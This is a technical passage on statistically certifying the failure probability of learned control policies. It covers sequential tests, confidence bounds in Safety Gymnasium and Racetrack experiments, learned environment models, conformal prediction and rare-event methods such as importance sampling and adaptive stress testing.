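With $p_0$ = 2.5% and $p_1$ = 5%, the test accepts a policy after 116 runs without a failure, and each failure postpones acceptance by about 28 runs. Testing the cart takes a little over 200 runs on average, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs more than 600. The sequential test gives no useful guarantee for a policy whose failure probability lies between 2.5% and 5%, because either answer is permitted. It also doesn't give a figure for the failure probability, so a customer who later wants a limit of 3% needs another test.

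### Mapping where a policy fails

Deep statistical model checking applies the method to a neural policy inside a formal model of the environment. The evaluator simulates the model and queries the policy for an action at every step. The technique's developers tested it on Racetrack, a grid game in which a vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting a wall. The policy controls the vehicle's velocity by choosing among nine actions. On a slippery track, an action has a 20% chance of having no effect, in which case the vehicle continues at its old velocity.

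The developers trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and estimated the failure probability separately for every starting cell, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. On a small map, the probability of a crash was mostly below 10%. On two other maps, it exceeded 50% from a significant part of the track. Estimates for each cell can be used to find problems that don't show up in the average reward. In one experiment, extending training from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes slightly raised the average reward but also produced an area near the start of the track from which the vehicle reached the goal less than 25% of the time.

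The same experiments support the claim that the number of states hardly matters. The developers divided one track into ever smaller cells until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell barely increased, and the time per cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map, because runs became longer. The policy's quality affected the number of runs more. Half-trained policies needed the most because their results varied most, while very good and very bad policies needed few.

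The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately, not to the map as a whole. If the evaluator tests 500 starting cells, on average up to 25 of the estimates may be off by more than 0.01.

Mazouni and colleagues note that the current tool requires a formal model written in the modelling language JANI. Counting failures doesn't require such a model, since any resettable simulator can produce runs. But if the model is small enough, a conventional model checker can use it to compute the best result any policy could achieve. The developers compared a learned policy with this best result on a track where actions failed half the time. Even a perfect policy would sometimes have crashed there, but the learned one did much worse away from the goal.

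### An acceptance test for a vendor's policy

In GS and colleagues' procedure, the customer first runs an acceptance test without added noise. A run is unsafe if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget, and unsafe and unfinished runs count as failures. The policy passes if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%.

They tested 12 policies in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A four-legged "ant" has to walk without exceeding a speed limit, and a car and a simpler "point" robot have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. For each robot, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, maximize only the reward. The "Lagrangian" version of each also penalizes the policy for exceeding a safety limit. Each policy then completed 10,000 runs with a safety budget of 100. The table shows six of the results:

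| Robot | Training algorithm | Task not completed | Safety budget exceeded | Either failure | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

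Only two of the 12 policies passed, the TRPO-Lagrangian ones for the ant and the point robot. The results justify counting both task failures and safety violations. The ant trained with TRPO almost always completed its task but also almost always broke the safety limit. The car trained with PPO-Lagrangian would have passed a test of safety alone, but it failed its task in one run out of ten.

The verdicts depend heavily on the safety budget. GS and colleagues trained the Lagrangian policies with a cost limit of 25, then allowed each test run a cost of 100. They also recalculated the bounds for other budgets, averaging them over several levels of small disturbances. For the ant trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, the average bound is 3.2% with a budget of 100 and 79.5% with a budget of 25. The budget of 100 therefore needs to be justified for the application, as does the 5%.

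### Adding noise to sensors and motors

In the second stage, GS and colleagues disturb what the policy observes, the actions it orders, or both. They use three levels of disturbance for each and calculate a bound from 10,000 new or existing runs for each of the nine combinations. The combinations where the bound is below 5% form what they call the policy's operational design domain, the conditions under which the customer may use it. They repeat this for Gaussian noise, uniform noise and what they describe as adversarial disturbances.

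Sensor noise raised the failure rate of the point robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian far more than motor noise did. Gaussian noise at a level of 0.10 on the actions left the rate almost unchanged, at 3.0% compared with 2.9% without noise, while a level of 0.05 on the observations raised it to 38.9%. The ant was sensitive to both. Motor noise at a level of 0.05 raised its failure rate from 0.8% to 13.1%, and sensor noise at the same level raised it to 92%. These differences are far larger than sampling error, and a customer who ran only the acceptance test would have missed them.

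For the car, the team also changed the mass, friction, action delay and layout of the surroundings. The layout had the largest effect. A change that GS and colleagues call "mild" raised the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate from 4.6% to 18.9%.

The adversarial results are harder to interpret. For the point robot, uniform sensor noise at a level of 0.05 raised the failure rate from 2.9% to 25.2%, but the adversarial disturbance at a level of 0.06 left it at 2.9%. A capable attacker can do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size, so either the two scales differ or the attack was too weak to find the harmful disturbances. Either way, the bound applies only to the attack the team ran, and a stronger one could cause failures more often than the bound allows.

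### Reading the certificates

Each certificate bounds the average failure probability over the starts and disturbances the evaluator chose, so some starts can fail much more often than the average, as with the carelessly parked carts. The evaluator can divide the starts into groups and certify each group separately, as in a map of starting cells, but every group needs its own runs.

The certificates also apply only at the tested noise levels. If a policy passes at action noise of 0 and 0.05, it probably also passes at 0.03, but the statistics don't establish that. The boundary of a certified region can also be misleading. For the car, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed the test without noise and passed it with Gaussian action noise of 0.05 and 0.10, but the noise didn't make the car safer. The failure rates were 4.6%, 4.4% and 4.4%, differences no larger than chance would produce. All three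 bounds were close to 5%, and small random differences put them on either side of it.

The same uncertainty means that a failed test doesn't prove a policy unsafe. The car's true failure probability without noise may well be below 5%. To show that this probability is too high, the evaluator would need a lower bound above 5%.

The TRPO-Lagrangian car's policy passes at seven of the nine settings with a delay, including all three with the longest one, and fails at all three settings without a delay. These results don't support GS and colleagues' own claim that the car isn't reliable when its actions are delayed. Most of the bounds are again within half a percentage point of the limit.

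The certificates for the average reward are correct in principle but too loose to be useful for the two goal tasks. The point robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian earned an average reward of 21.7, but its certified lower bound is −278. The gap of 300 implies that the calculation assumed rewards could span a range of 20,000. With that range, narrowing the gap to 1 would take about 900 million runs. The bound applies only to the average, so a single run can earn less, although GS and colleagues describe it in one place as the minimum reward the agent would receive.

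Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for rewards, which limits the error in the whole observed distribution at once. Suppose rewards can't fall below 0, and none of the 10,000 runs earned more than 50. At the confidence used for the point robot, the true distribution could have at most 1.5% more of its probability at 0 than the runs showed. If the observed average were 21.7, the true average could therefore be at most 0.75 lower, even if the theoretical maximum reward were 20,000. The method still requires a lower limit on the reward, and a very low limit would make the bound loose again.

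### Many bounds at once

If each of nine bounds has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of them is false can be as high as 61%. GS and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the total at 10% by allowing each bound a 10%/9, or 1.1%, chance of being false. Supporting a 5% limit on the failure probability then takes 88 runs without a failure at each grid point, instead of 45.

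One of the published verdicts depends on the correction. In 10,000 runs without noise, the car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed 460 times. If this had been the only planned test, the bound at 90% confidence would have been about 4.9%, and the car would have passed. Because this test was one of nine grid points, the bound is 5.1%, and the car fails. The customer should therefore decide before testing which claims must all hold at once.

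In these experiments, each correction covers only the 9 to 15 grid points for one policy and one kind of disturbance. There are 52 such grids, with 516 bounds in total, and on average up to five of the grids could contain a false bound. This affects anyone who searches all the results for the best policy, but not a customer who considers one policy and one kind of disturbance. Making all 516 bounds hold together would have loosened them only slightly, because the extra margin grows slowly with the number of bounds. The car's bound would have risen from 5.1% to about 5.4%.

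Averaging the bounds is not a valid alternative. GS and colleagues do this when they compare different limits on the failure probability. For the ant trained with TRPO-Lagrangian under adversarial disturbances, the nine bounds average 3.2%, so they list the ant as passing the 5% limit. But the bounds at two of the nine points are 5.1% and 6.9%, so a customer who operates the robot at either point has no certificate for the 5% limit.

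Selecting among policies causes the same problem even if nobody publishes the rejected ones. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a policy during training, each with a failure probability of 3%, and tests every version in 100 runs. There is a 62% chance that at least one version has no failures. The upper bound for that version at 95% confidence would be 2.95%, which is below the true 3%. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version before testing it in fresh runs. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) does this. It fixes the policy and all settings, draws test episodes independently of training and model selection, and divides the permitted error between the two quantities it bounds.

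### Dependent runs

All these formulas assume independent runs. A programming mistake can break this assumption even if the evaluator resets the simulator before every run. For example, a script that uses the same 100 random seeds ten times produces 1,000 runs, but only 100 different ones. If none of them fails, the evaluator would report a bound of 0.3%, although 100 different runs justify a bound of only 2.95%. For the cart, there is an 18% chance that none of the 100 different runs fails, and the evaluator would then report 0.3% when the true failure probability is 1.69%.

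Physical test runs can be dependent in less obvious ways. If an evaluator runs a real cart 1,000 times on the same dry day, all the runs share the same floor conditions. They can bound the failure probability for that day, but they sample only one day of the year. A policy that keeps learning or remembers earlier runs also breaks the assumption, because its failure probability can change during the test.

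### Stopping when the results look good

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance. GS and colleagues suggest testing adaptively, adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. Giving up early on a hopeless policy can't lead to a false acceptance, but accepting a policy at the first favourable count can raise the probability of false acceptance above the bound's nominal error rate.

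In their figures for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, the bound is low enough after 45 runs without a failure, 77 runs with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. If an evaluator checks at each of these points and accepts the policy as soon as it passes, the chance of accepting a policy whose true failure probability is just above 5% is about 20%, twice what 90% confidence allows. Further checks would raise it more.

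An evaluator who wants to check four times can divide the permitted error among the checks, but the first check then requires 72 runs without a failure instead of 45. The sequential test described above avoids the problem because its limits already allow for a check after every run. A confidence sequence also allows the evaluator to stop at any time, because it gives a series of numerical bounds that all hold simultaneously at the stated confidence. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies these sequences for environments whose transition probabilities the evaluator has to learn from interaction.

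### Choices without probabilities

Sampling requires a probability for everything that can vary. If the environment is non-deterministic, the simulator still has to select the next state, and many tools do so uniformly at random. The resulting bound is valid for an assumed distribution that nobody has observed.

Suppose a forklift may cross the cart's path at any of 1,000 moments, and only one of them leads to a collision. A simulator that picks the moment uniformly gives a failure probability of 0.1%. If the driver's schedule always has the forklift cross at that moment, every run ends in a collision. More simulated runs make the 0.1% estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the worst case.

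If there are only a few choices, the evaluator can fix each one, calculate a separate bound and correct for the number of bounds. This works for three forklift schedules, but not for a driver who reacts differently at every step. Two options at each of 20 steps give more than a million sequences, and a driver who responds to random slides has even more strategies. In that case, the evaluator has to use a model to prove a bound for the worst choice, or search for harmful choices and accept that the search may miss some.

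## Long horizons and models learned from runs

A count of failed runs bounds the failure probability only up to the step where the evaluator stops each run. The cart on the slippery floor fails in 1.69% of 20-step runs, but if it runs indefinitely, it eventually fails with probability 1. A requirement without a horizon, such as "the cart never hits the wall", also depends on steps that no test has reached. An evaluator can learn how single steps behave and calculate what happens over many of them, but this requires extra assumptions about the system.

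### What finite runs leave open

The dock holds the cart in place between 1.05 and 1.1. If its latch never breaks, a cart that starts at 3 fails with probability 4.90%, however long it runs. If the latch breaks with a probability of one in a million per step and stays broken, every cart eventually fails, so the failure probability is 100%. An evaluator who watches 10,000 runs of 100 steps has about a 40% chance of never seeing the latch break, and in that case the data look just like data from a perfect dock. More runs would reduce that chance, but a rarer break would raise it again, so no fixed number of runs is enough for every system.

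An evaluator who sees the latch break once knows that it can break, but can't rule out a break by watching any number of steps without one. For the cart without a dock, seeing a few slides is therefore enough to conclude that the cart is certain to fail eventually, provided the slide probability is the same at every position and time.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

Suppose the evaluator knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. The evaluator can then rule out a transition from a state after visiting that state enough times without seeing it. The number of visits needed is the same as the number of failure-free runs needed to show that the failure probability is below $p_{\min}$. At 99% confidence, that is 459 visits if $p_{\min}$ is 1%, and about 4.6 million if $p_{\min}$ is one in a million.

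Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, consider a known $p_{\min}$ a relatively light assumption in many realistic settings, such as chemical systems with known reaction rates. The assumption is also reasonable for a simulator whose author can look up the smallest probability in the code. For a physical latch, $p_{\min}$ is a guess, and an evaluator who guessed 1% would declare the latch unbreakable after 459 steps without a break.

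A bound on the number of states doesn't help without $p_{\min}$, because a perfect dock and a breakable one can have the same states. With both, the evaluator knows that if failure is possible from some state of an $m$-state system, it happens within $m$ steps with probability at least $p_{\min}^m$. For 20 states and $p_{\min}$ = 1%, this lower bound is $10^{-40}$, too small to be useful. Some methods instead require the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the system's starting state no longer matters. Ashok and colleagues point out that computing it is at least as hard as the original problem.

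A discount factor $\gamma$ changes the question. A failure at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$, so late failures hardly matter. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, failures after step 459 can add less than 0.01 to the total, and runs of that length are long enough. As Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, note, this makes guarantees for discounted and finite-horizon goals straightforward. The cart's discounted value is

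$$\left(\frac{0.01\,\gamma}{1-0.99\,\gamma}\right)^2 = 0.247$$

This is the probability that the cart fails before its owner retires it, given a 1% chance of retirement before each step. That may suit a fleet with a limited service life, but it doesn't show whether the cart ever fails.

### Learning the transitions of an unknown system

The algorithm by Ashok and colleagues simulates the system and counts how often each state and action led to each next state. It doesn't need a list of states in advance, but it must recognise a state that comes up again. If action $a$ in state $s$ occurred $n$ times and led to $t$ in $k$ of them, the algorithm uses the lower estimate

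$$\hat P(s,a,t) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{k}{n} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_T)}{2n}}\right)$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted error for one transition. The lower estimates for a state and action add up to less than 1. For an upper bound on the failure probability, the algorithm assumes that the missing probability leads straight to failure. For a lower bound, it assumes that it never does.

In one example, a state leads to a target or a dead end, each with probability 0.5. After five samples, four of them dead ends, subtracting the margin of error from the observed frequency gives a lower estimate of 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 for the dead end, so the probability of reaching the target is at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the interval is about 0.1 wide. An older method that did not count how often each outcome occurred needed more than a billion steps to update its bounds once.

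Loops need separate treatment because a state's upper bound can depend on itself. A docked cart stays docked at the next step, for example, so its upper bound would never fall from a starting value of 1. The algorithm therefore looks for groups of states that a run might never leave. It uses $p_{\min}$ to decide when it has seen every state and action in a group often enough to rule out an unseen exit. It then treats the group as closed and sets the probability of failure from there to 0.

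The evaluator chooses a total error $\delta$. The algorithm assigns half of it to the first round of calculations, a quarter to the next and so on, so the bounds remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. It divides each round's share equally among all transitions that might exist, assuming $1/p_{\min}$ transitions for each state and action.

The published proof has a gap here. It reserves no error for missed exits, on the grounds that a missed exit would contradict the lower estimates. But the inequality behind this step is false, for example, when $p_{\min}$ is 0.5 and an action has two possible outcomes. Reserving half of the error for missed exits repairs the guarantee. With $p_{\min}$ = 1%, this adds only about 69 observations for each state and action.

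Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 standard problems, some with an opponent. When it knew only $p_{\min}$, it narrowed the answer to an interval less than 0.1 wide on six of them and learned nothing on five. When it also knew how many next states each action could have, the interval was less than 0.01 wide on 15. The table shows four results, two of them from a longer list in the appendix:

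| Problem | True probability | Only $p_{\min}$ known | Number of next states also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man game, crash | 55.1% | 54.8–55.6% | 55.1–55.1% |
| Consensus protocol, disagreement | 10.8% | 6.9–24.0% | 10.4–11.3% |
| File transfer, success not reported | 0.04% | 0–19.4% | 0–0.23% |
| Artificial chain with 41 states | 70% | 0–100% | 10.9–98.7% |

The file transfer is closest to an evaluator's problem, because a good policy also rarely fails. With only $p_{\min}$ known, half an hour of simulation gave an upper bound almost 500 times the true value. The 41-state chain shows that even a small system can be hard to verify.

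### A learned model of the cart

With a finite horizon, the evaluator doesn't need $p_{\min}$. They count transitions, put a confidence interval around each probability, divide the permitted error among the intervals and compute the worst case in the resulting interval MDP.

Suppose an evaluator observes 1,000 steps of the cart and sees 10 slides. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the slide probability is 0.48% to 1.83%. The failure probability over 20 steps is therefore between 0.41% and 5.1%. An evaluator who needs only an upper bound can allocate the whole 5% error to that side, which lowers the bound on the failure probability to 4.4%.

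The same 1,000 steps would make 50 complete runs. Counting failures in those runs would give an upper bound of 5.8% if none failed and 9.1% if one did. The learned model gives a better bound because it also uses slides from runs that ended safely. With the model, the evaluator needs about 70,000 steps, or 3,500 runs, for an 80% chance of certifying the customer's limit of 2%, compared with 12,000 runs to certify the cart by counting failures. The model also bounds the failure probability over horizons longer than any run. Over 200 steps, the range is 25% to 88%, which is wide but contains the true value of 59.5%.

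These gains depend on assuming that the cart is equally likely to slide at every position. Without this assumption, the evaluator needs separate intervals for positions near the wall and far from it. The policy rarely goes near the wall, where a slide is fatal, so only about 84 of the 1,000 steps provide data there. With one slide in those steps and nine elsewhere, the interval for positions near the wall reaches up to 6.5%, and the bound over 20 steps rises from 4.4% to 14%.

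Dividing the error among many intervals widens each one much less. If the cart's interval were one of 1,000 and got a thousandth of the 5%, its upper limit would rise from 1.7% to 2.9%.

As with complete runs, the number of observations has to be fixed in advance, but the number of visits to a state usually depends on how the runs went. One solution is to fix a number of visits for each state, use only that many, and make no claim about states with fewer. Confidence sequences avoid discarding data.

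### Getting more from the same samples

Meggendorfer and colleagues found that most methods of this kind use Hoeffding's inequality and spread the permitted error evenly over all transitions. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper–Pearson or a corrected Wilson interval reduced the samples needed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44. Leaving out transitions that can't affect the answer often saved far more samples. For example, if every path from a state leads to failure, the probabilities along the way don't matter.

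With all improvements combined, a protocol for assigning network addresses needed 112 samples instead of 8,880 for an interval about 0.07 wide. On six of nine problems, the number of samples fell by more than a factor of ten. One of these, a wireless protocol, needed 179,046 samples instead of 2.5 million, but the resulting interval was 0.91 wide, which barely narrows down the answer.

In these experiments, the team knew which transitions were possible and could sample every state equally often. An evaluator who can restart only at the beginning of a run gets most samples from the states the policy visits often.

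### Groups that mix different situations

Counting works only if states recur, and positions measured to many decimal places almost never do. The evaluator therefore has to group states, and the grouping can break the Markov property, which requires the next state to depend only on the current one.

Suppose the evaluator puts all positions above 0 and up to 1.5 into one group. This group includes both carts that have slid once, which fail at the next slide, and carts that have not slid, which survive it. In 20-step runs starting from position 3, about 0.094% of the steps from this group end at the wall. A model with that rate reproduces the failure probability of about 1.7% over 20 steps. Over 200 steps it gives 17%, but the true probability is 59.5%, because carts are more likely to have already slid in longer runs. More 20-step runs would narrow the interval around the estimated rate but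 would not correct this error.

An unmeasured quantity can also make a learned model wrong over many steps, even when its average rate per step is correct. If the floor is dry on half of all days, with no slides, and damp on the other half, with slides in 2% of steps, the overall rate is 1%. A model that uses this rate for every step gives a 1.69% probability of at least two slides in 20 steps. The true probability is 3.0%, half of the 5.99% for damp days. Estimating the probability directly from complete runs would give the right answer if each run took place on a randomly chosen day.

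An evaluator can check a learned model by comparing its predictions with longer, new runs. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the grouped model would predict about 17 failures, but the evaluator would see about 60.

### Learning models to test policies

In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) use an algorithm to find the states. They record 2,500 runs of an existing policy, reduce the measurements to a few informative quantities and sort them into clusters. Automata learning, which infers a finite-state model from observed behaviour, then builds an MDP. It starts with a tree of all recorded histories and merges branches whose futures don't differ significantly. If the same cluster has different futures depending on what came before, it becomes several states, which partly restores the Markov property. The team then computes the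 best policy for the model, runs it in the real environment and adds the new runs to the data.

In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the recorded runs contained 560,000 measurements, all different. The algorithm reduced them to 512 clusters and about 1,100 model states. The policy computed from this model landed successfully in 81% of runs when a person had chosen the informative quantities, but in only 35% when a standard statistical method chose them. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a policy computed from a 213-state model reached the goal in 88% of runs.

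These results show that the models capture much of what matters for the task, but the results don't bound any policy's failure probability. The transition probabilities are observed frequencies without confidence intervals, and the grouping is inexact enough that the team tracks up to four possible model states at once.

The models can still guide testing. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), the later conference version, uses them to choose situations that cover the environment, compares two policies in each, and reports significant differences in how often the policies failed. Muškardin's *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024) explains that a test is valid only if at least one of the policies reaches a safe state from the chosen situation. This excludes situations where failure is unavoidable, but it also discards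 any avoidable fault that all the tested policies share.

How coarsely to group remains an open problem. Muškardin also studied recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step, on tasks where the correct states were known. Clusters of the networks' internal values matched the correct states perfectly in only 58% of cases, and on more complex tasks the clusters no longer corresponded to the correct states. An evaluator therefore can't assume that automatically found clusters are the states the model needs.

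### Conformal prediction for whole runs

Conformal prediction avoids the need for correct states. It turns any prediction of a run, even a poor one, into a region that contains the next run with a chosen probability. The evaluator records $n$ fresh calibration runs and scores each by its largest distance from the prediction. The region then extends to the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

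If the next run comes from the same distribution, it stays inside the region at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The regions for all the steps form a reachable set, which here contains the system's state only with high probability.

For a cart that starts at 3, let the prediction be the path without slides. Of 1,000 calibration runs over 20 steps, about 818 match it exactly, 165 have one slide and deviate by 1, and 17 fail and deviate by more. For 95% coverage, $k$ is 951 and the score is 1. The predicted path never comes within 1 of the wall, so the region excludes the wall and the failure probability is at most 5%. For 99% coverage, the score comes from one of the failed runs, and the region includes the wall. Directly counting the 17 failures gives a tighter bound of 2.54%. However, the evaluator can later check the region against other obstacles without new runs.

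The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, and one unlucky set can give less. To be 95% confident that the set actually drawn gives at least 95% coverage, the evaluator uses the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st, by the same binomial calculation as Clopper–Pearson. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses this stronger guarantee. The method fits a model to data by least squares and calibrates the model's error when predicting a run without corrections along the way. It then uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes that are easy to transform, to calculate where whole sets of starts and inputs can lead. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) applies principal component analysis, which summarises correlated measurements in fewer numbers, to stochastic systems.

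An evaluator who knows the dynamics can limit conformal prediction to the part that is hard to model. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this for systems with neural perception, though its reachability analysis also uses the neural networks. If the dynamics are unknown, the evaluator can use a learned model instead.

The guarantee no longer applies if the deployed system behaves differently from the calibration runs. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a robust version of conformal prediction to account for such differences. For example, if a change alters the probability of any event by at most two percentage points, a region built for 97% coverage still has at least 95% coverage.

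Scoring each run as a whole requires fewer calibration runs than scoring each step separately. The minimum is $1/\alpha - 1$ runs, where $\alpha$ is the permitted probability that the system leaves the region. A 95% region for all 20 steps together therefore requires at least 19 runs, while 20 separate regions, each with a twentieth of the permitted error, require at least 399. Lowering $\alpha$ to one in a million raises the minimum for a single region to 999,999.

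## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Counting failures in complete runs is practical for a limit of 1%, but not for a limit of one in a million. Suppose the cart moves to a much better floor, where it slides in each step with probability $10^{-4}$ instead of 0.01. It still fails at its second slide, so its failure probability over 20 steps is

$$\mu = 1 - 0.9999^{20} - 20 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999^{19} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-6}$$

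An estimate of such a small number is useful only if its error is small compared with the number itself. After $N$ plain runs, the relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

where $N\mu$ is the expected number of failures. The precision therefore depends on how many failures the evaluator sees, and a relative error of 10% takes about 100 of them. For the cart, that means about 53 million runs. The same problem arises in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), where a learned policy for the Go2 robot fails about once in 2,800 runs. Collecting 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

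### Making failures more common

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator so that failures happen often, then corrects for the change. Each failed run is weighted by the true probability of its random events divided by their altered probability, and each safe run counts as 0. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the true failure probability, as long as every failing run that can happen in reality can also happen in the altered simulator.

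For the cart, the evaluator could raise the slide probability to 0.1. A failed run with $k$ slides then has the weight

$$W = \left(\frac{0.0001}{0.1}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.9999}{0.9}\right)^{20-k}$$

| Slides in the run | Share of altered runs | Counts as | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 39.2% | 0 (safe) | 0 |
| 2 | 28.5% | $6.65 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.897 \times 10^{-6}$ |
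| 3 | 19.0% | $5.99 \times 10^{-9}$ | $0.001 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 4 or more | 13.3% | at most $5.4 \times 10^{-12}$ | negligible |

Almost the entire estimate comes from runs with exactly two slides. If 71 of 250 runs have two slides, the estimate is $71/250 \times 6.65 \times 10^{-6}$, or $1.89 \times 10^{-6}$. The variance of one run's result, divided by $\mu^2$, is

$$\frac{0.285 \times (6.65 \times 10^{-6})^2}{(1.90 \times 10^{-6})^2} - 1 \approx 2.5$$

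The relative error after $N$ runs is therefore $\sqrt{2.5/N}$, which falls to 10% at 250 runs. For plain sampling, the variance ratio is about 527,000 instead of 2.5.

The evaluator needs to know the true slide probability, but not how the policy works internally. Even if the policy chooses its actions at random, the evaluator can leave how it chooses them unchanged, so the unknown action probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight and cancel.

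### How far to change the probabilities

A slide probability of 0.1 is the best constant choice for the cart because it produces two slides per run on average. At 0.5 almost every run fails, but nearly all of the failing runs have far more than two slides, so their weights are close to zero. Reaching a relative error of 10% at 0.5 would take about 550,000 runs. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that seeing more failures does not by itself make an estimate better than one from plain sampling.

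Long runs make it harder to choose the slide probability for importance sampling, because each run's weight is a product with one factor per step. Over 200 steps, plain sampling needs about 510,000 runs for a 10% error. Importance sampling with the slide probability still at 0.1 needs about 54 million, even if each run stops as soon as it fails. The best constant slide probability would be close to 0.01.

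Letting the altered probability depend on the state works even better. With $k$ steps left, the cart should slide with probability $2/k$ if it has not slid yet and $1/k$ if it has slid once. Every run then fails, and all the weights lie within 0.2% of the true failure probability, so a single run would be enough. But choosing these probabilities requires knowing how likely failure is from each state, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a sampler to approximate such state-dependent probabilities. They combine several samplers so that the estimate can cover several types of failure, and report better accuracy than several earlier methods on a control task.

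### Restarting runs from states closer to failure

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged. The evaluator chooses a measure of how close a run is to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a series of thresholds. Whenever a run crosses the first threshold, the simulator saves its state. The evaluator starts new runs from the saved states, with fresh randomness, and records what fraction cross the next threshold. The estimate is the product of these fractions:

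$$\mu = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(\text{fail} \mid L_{K-1})$$

where $L_i$ means that the run crosses threshold $i$. If a failure probability of one in a million divides into six stages of one in ten, about 5,400 runs per stage give a relative error of 10%. That makes 32,400 runs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The calculation assumes that the restarted runs are independent. In practice, runs copied from the same state share a history, so more are necessary.

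*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes an adaptive version that sets the thresholds by discarding a fixed fraction of the runs at each stage, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess them. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), the procedure replaces the discarded runs by re-simulating some of the remaining ones from an intermediate time.

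Splitting works poorly for the cart because the cart slides without warning, so no state shortly before a slide is worth copying. It works better for a car that drifts gradually out of its lane. The cart's only useful intermediate stage is the first slide, which happens in 0.2% of runs. Of the runs restarted after a first slide, about 0.095% slide again in time. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 120,000 initial runs and 240,000 restarts, roughly 150 times fewer than plain sampling but over a thousand times more than importance sampling.

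A saved state must contain everything that affects the rest of the run, including any memory inside the policy. If the policy runs behind a remote interface, the evaluator may be unable to save that memory. The evaluator can sometimes instead replay the run from its start with the same random inputs and branch off at the chosen step, but this works only if the policy repeats its earlier actions.

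### Searching for the most likely failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes estimating the failure probability from finding the most likely failure. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that controls the simulator's random events, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. The agent earns a reward for causing a failure and higher rewards for more probable events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes using the method to look for the most likely near misses in tests of a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. An extension finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, which is useful when a vendor releases a new version.

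For the cart, the most likely failing run has slides in the first two steps, with a probability of $10^{-8}$. The total probability of failure is 190 times higher, because the two slides can fall in any of 190 pairs of steps. The search would give an engineer a concrete failure to examine, but a customer can't use that run's probability as an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a search agent rewarded for probable events may learn to cause only ordinary ones and never find a failure. Designers often add a hint, such as a reward for bringing a car closer to a pedestrian, but a good hint isn't always available. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm for tasks whose rewards give little guidance. It found failures in a simulated pedestrian crossing without the distance hint,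 including in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

All these methods treat the policy as a black box but need access to part of the environment. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) requires a simulator that can return to an initial state and advance one step with a chosen disturbance. After each step, the simulator must report the probability of the transition and whether a failure has occurred. Importance sampling requires control of the random inputs and knowledge of their true probabilities, while splitting requires saved states. A live system usually meets none of these requirements, because testers can't set the probability that a real floor is slippery to 0.1 or return a crashed car to the moment before it left its lane.

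### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

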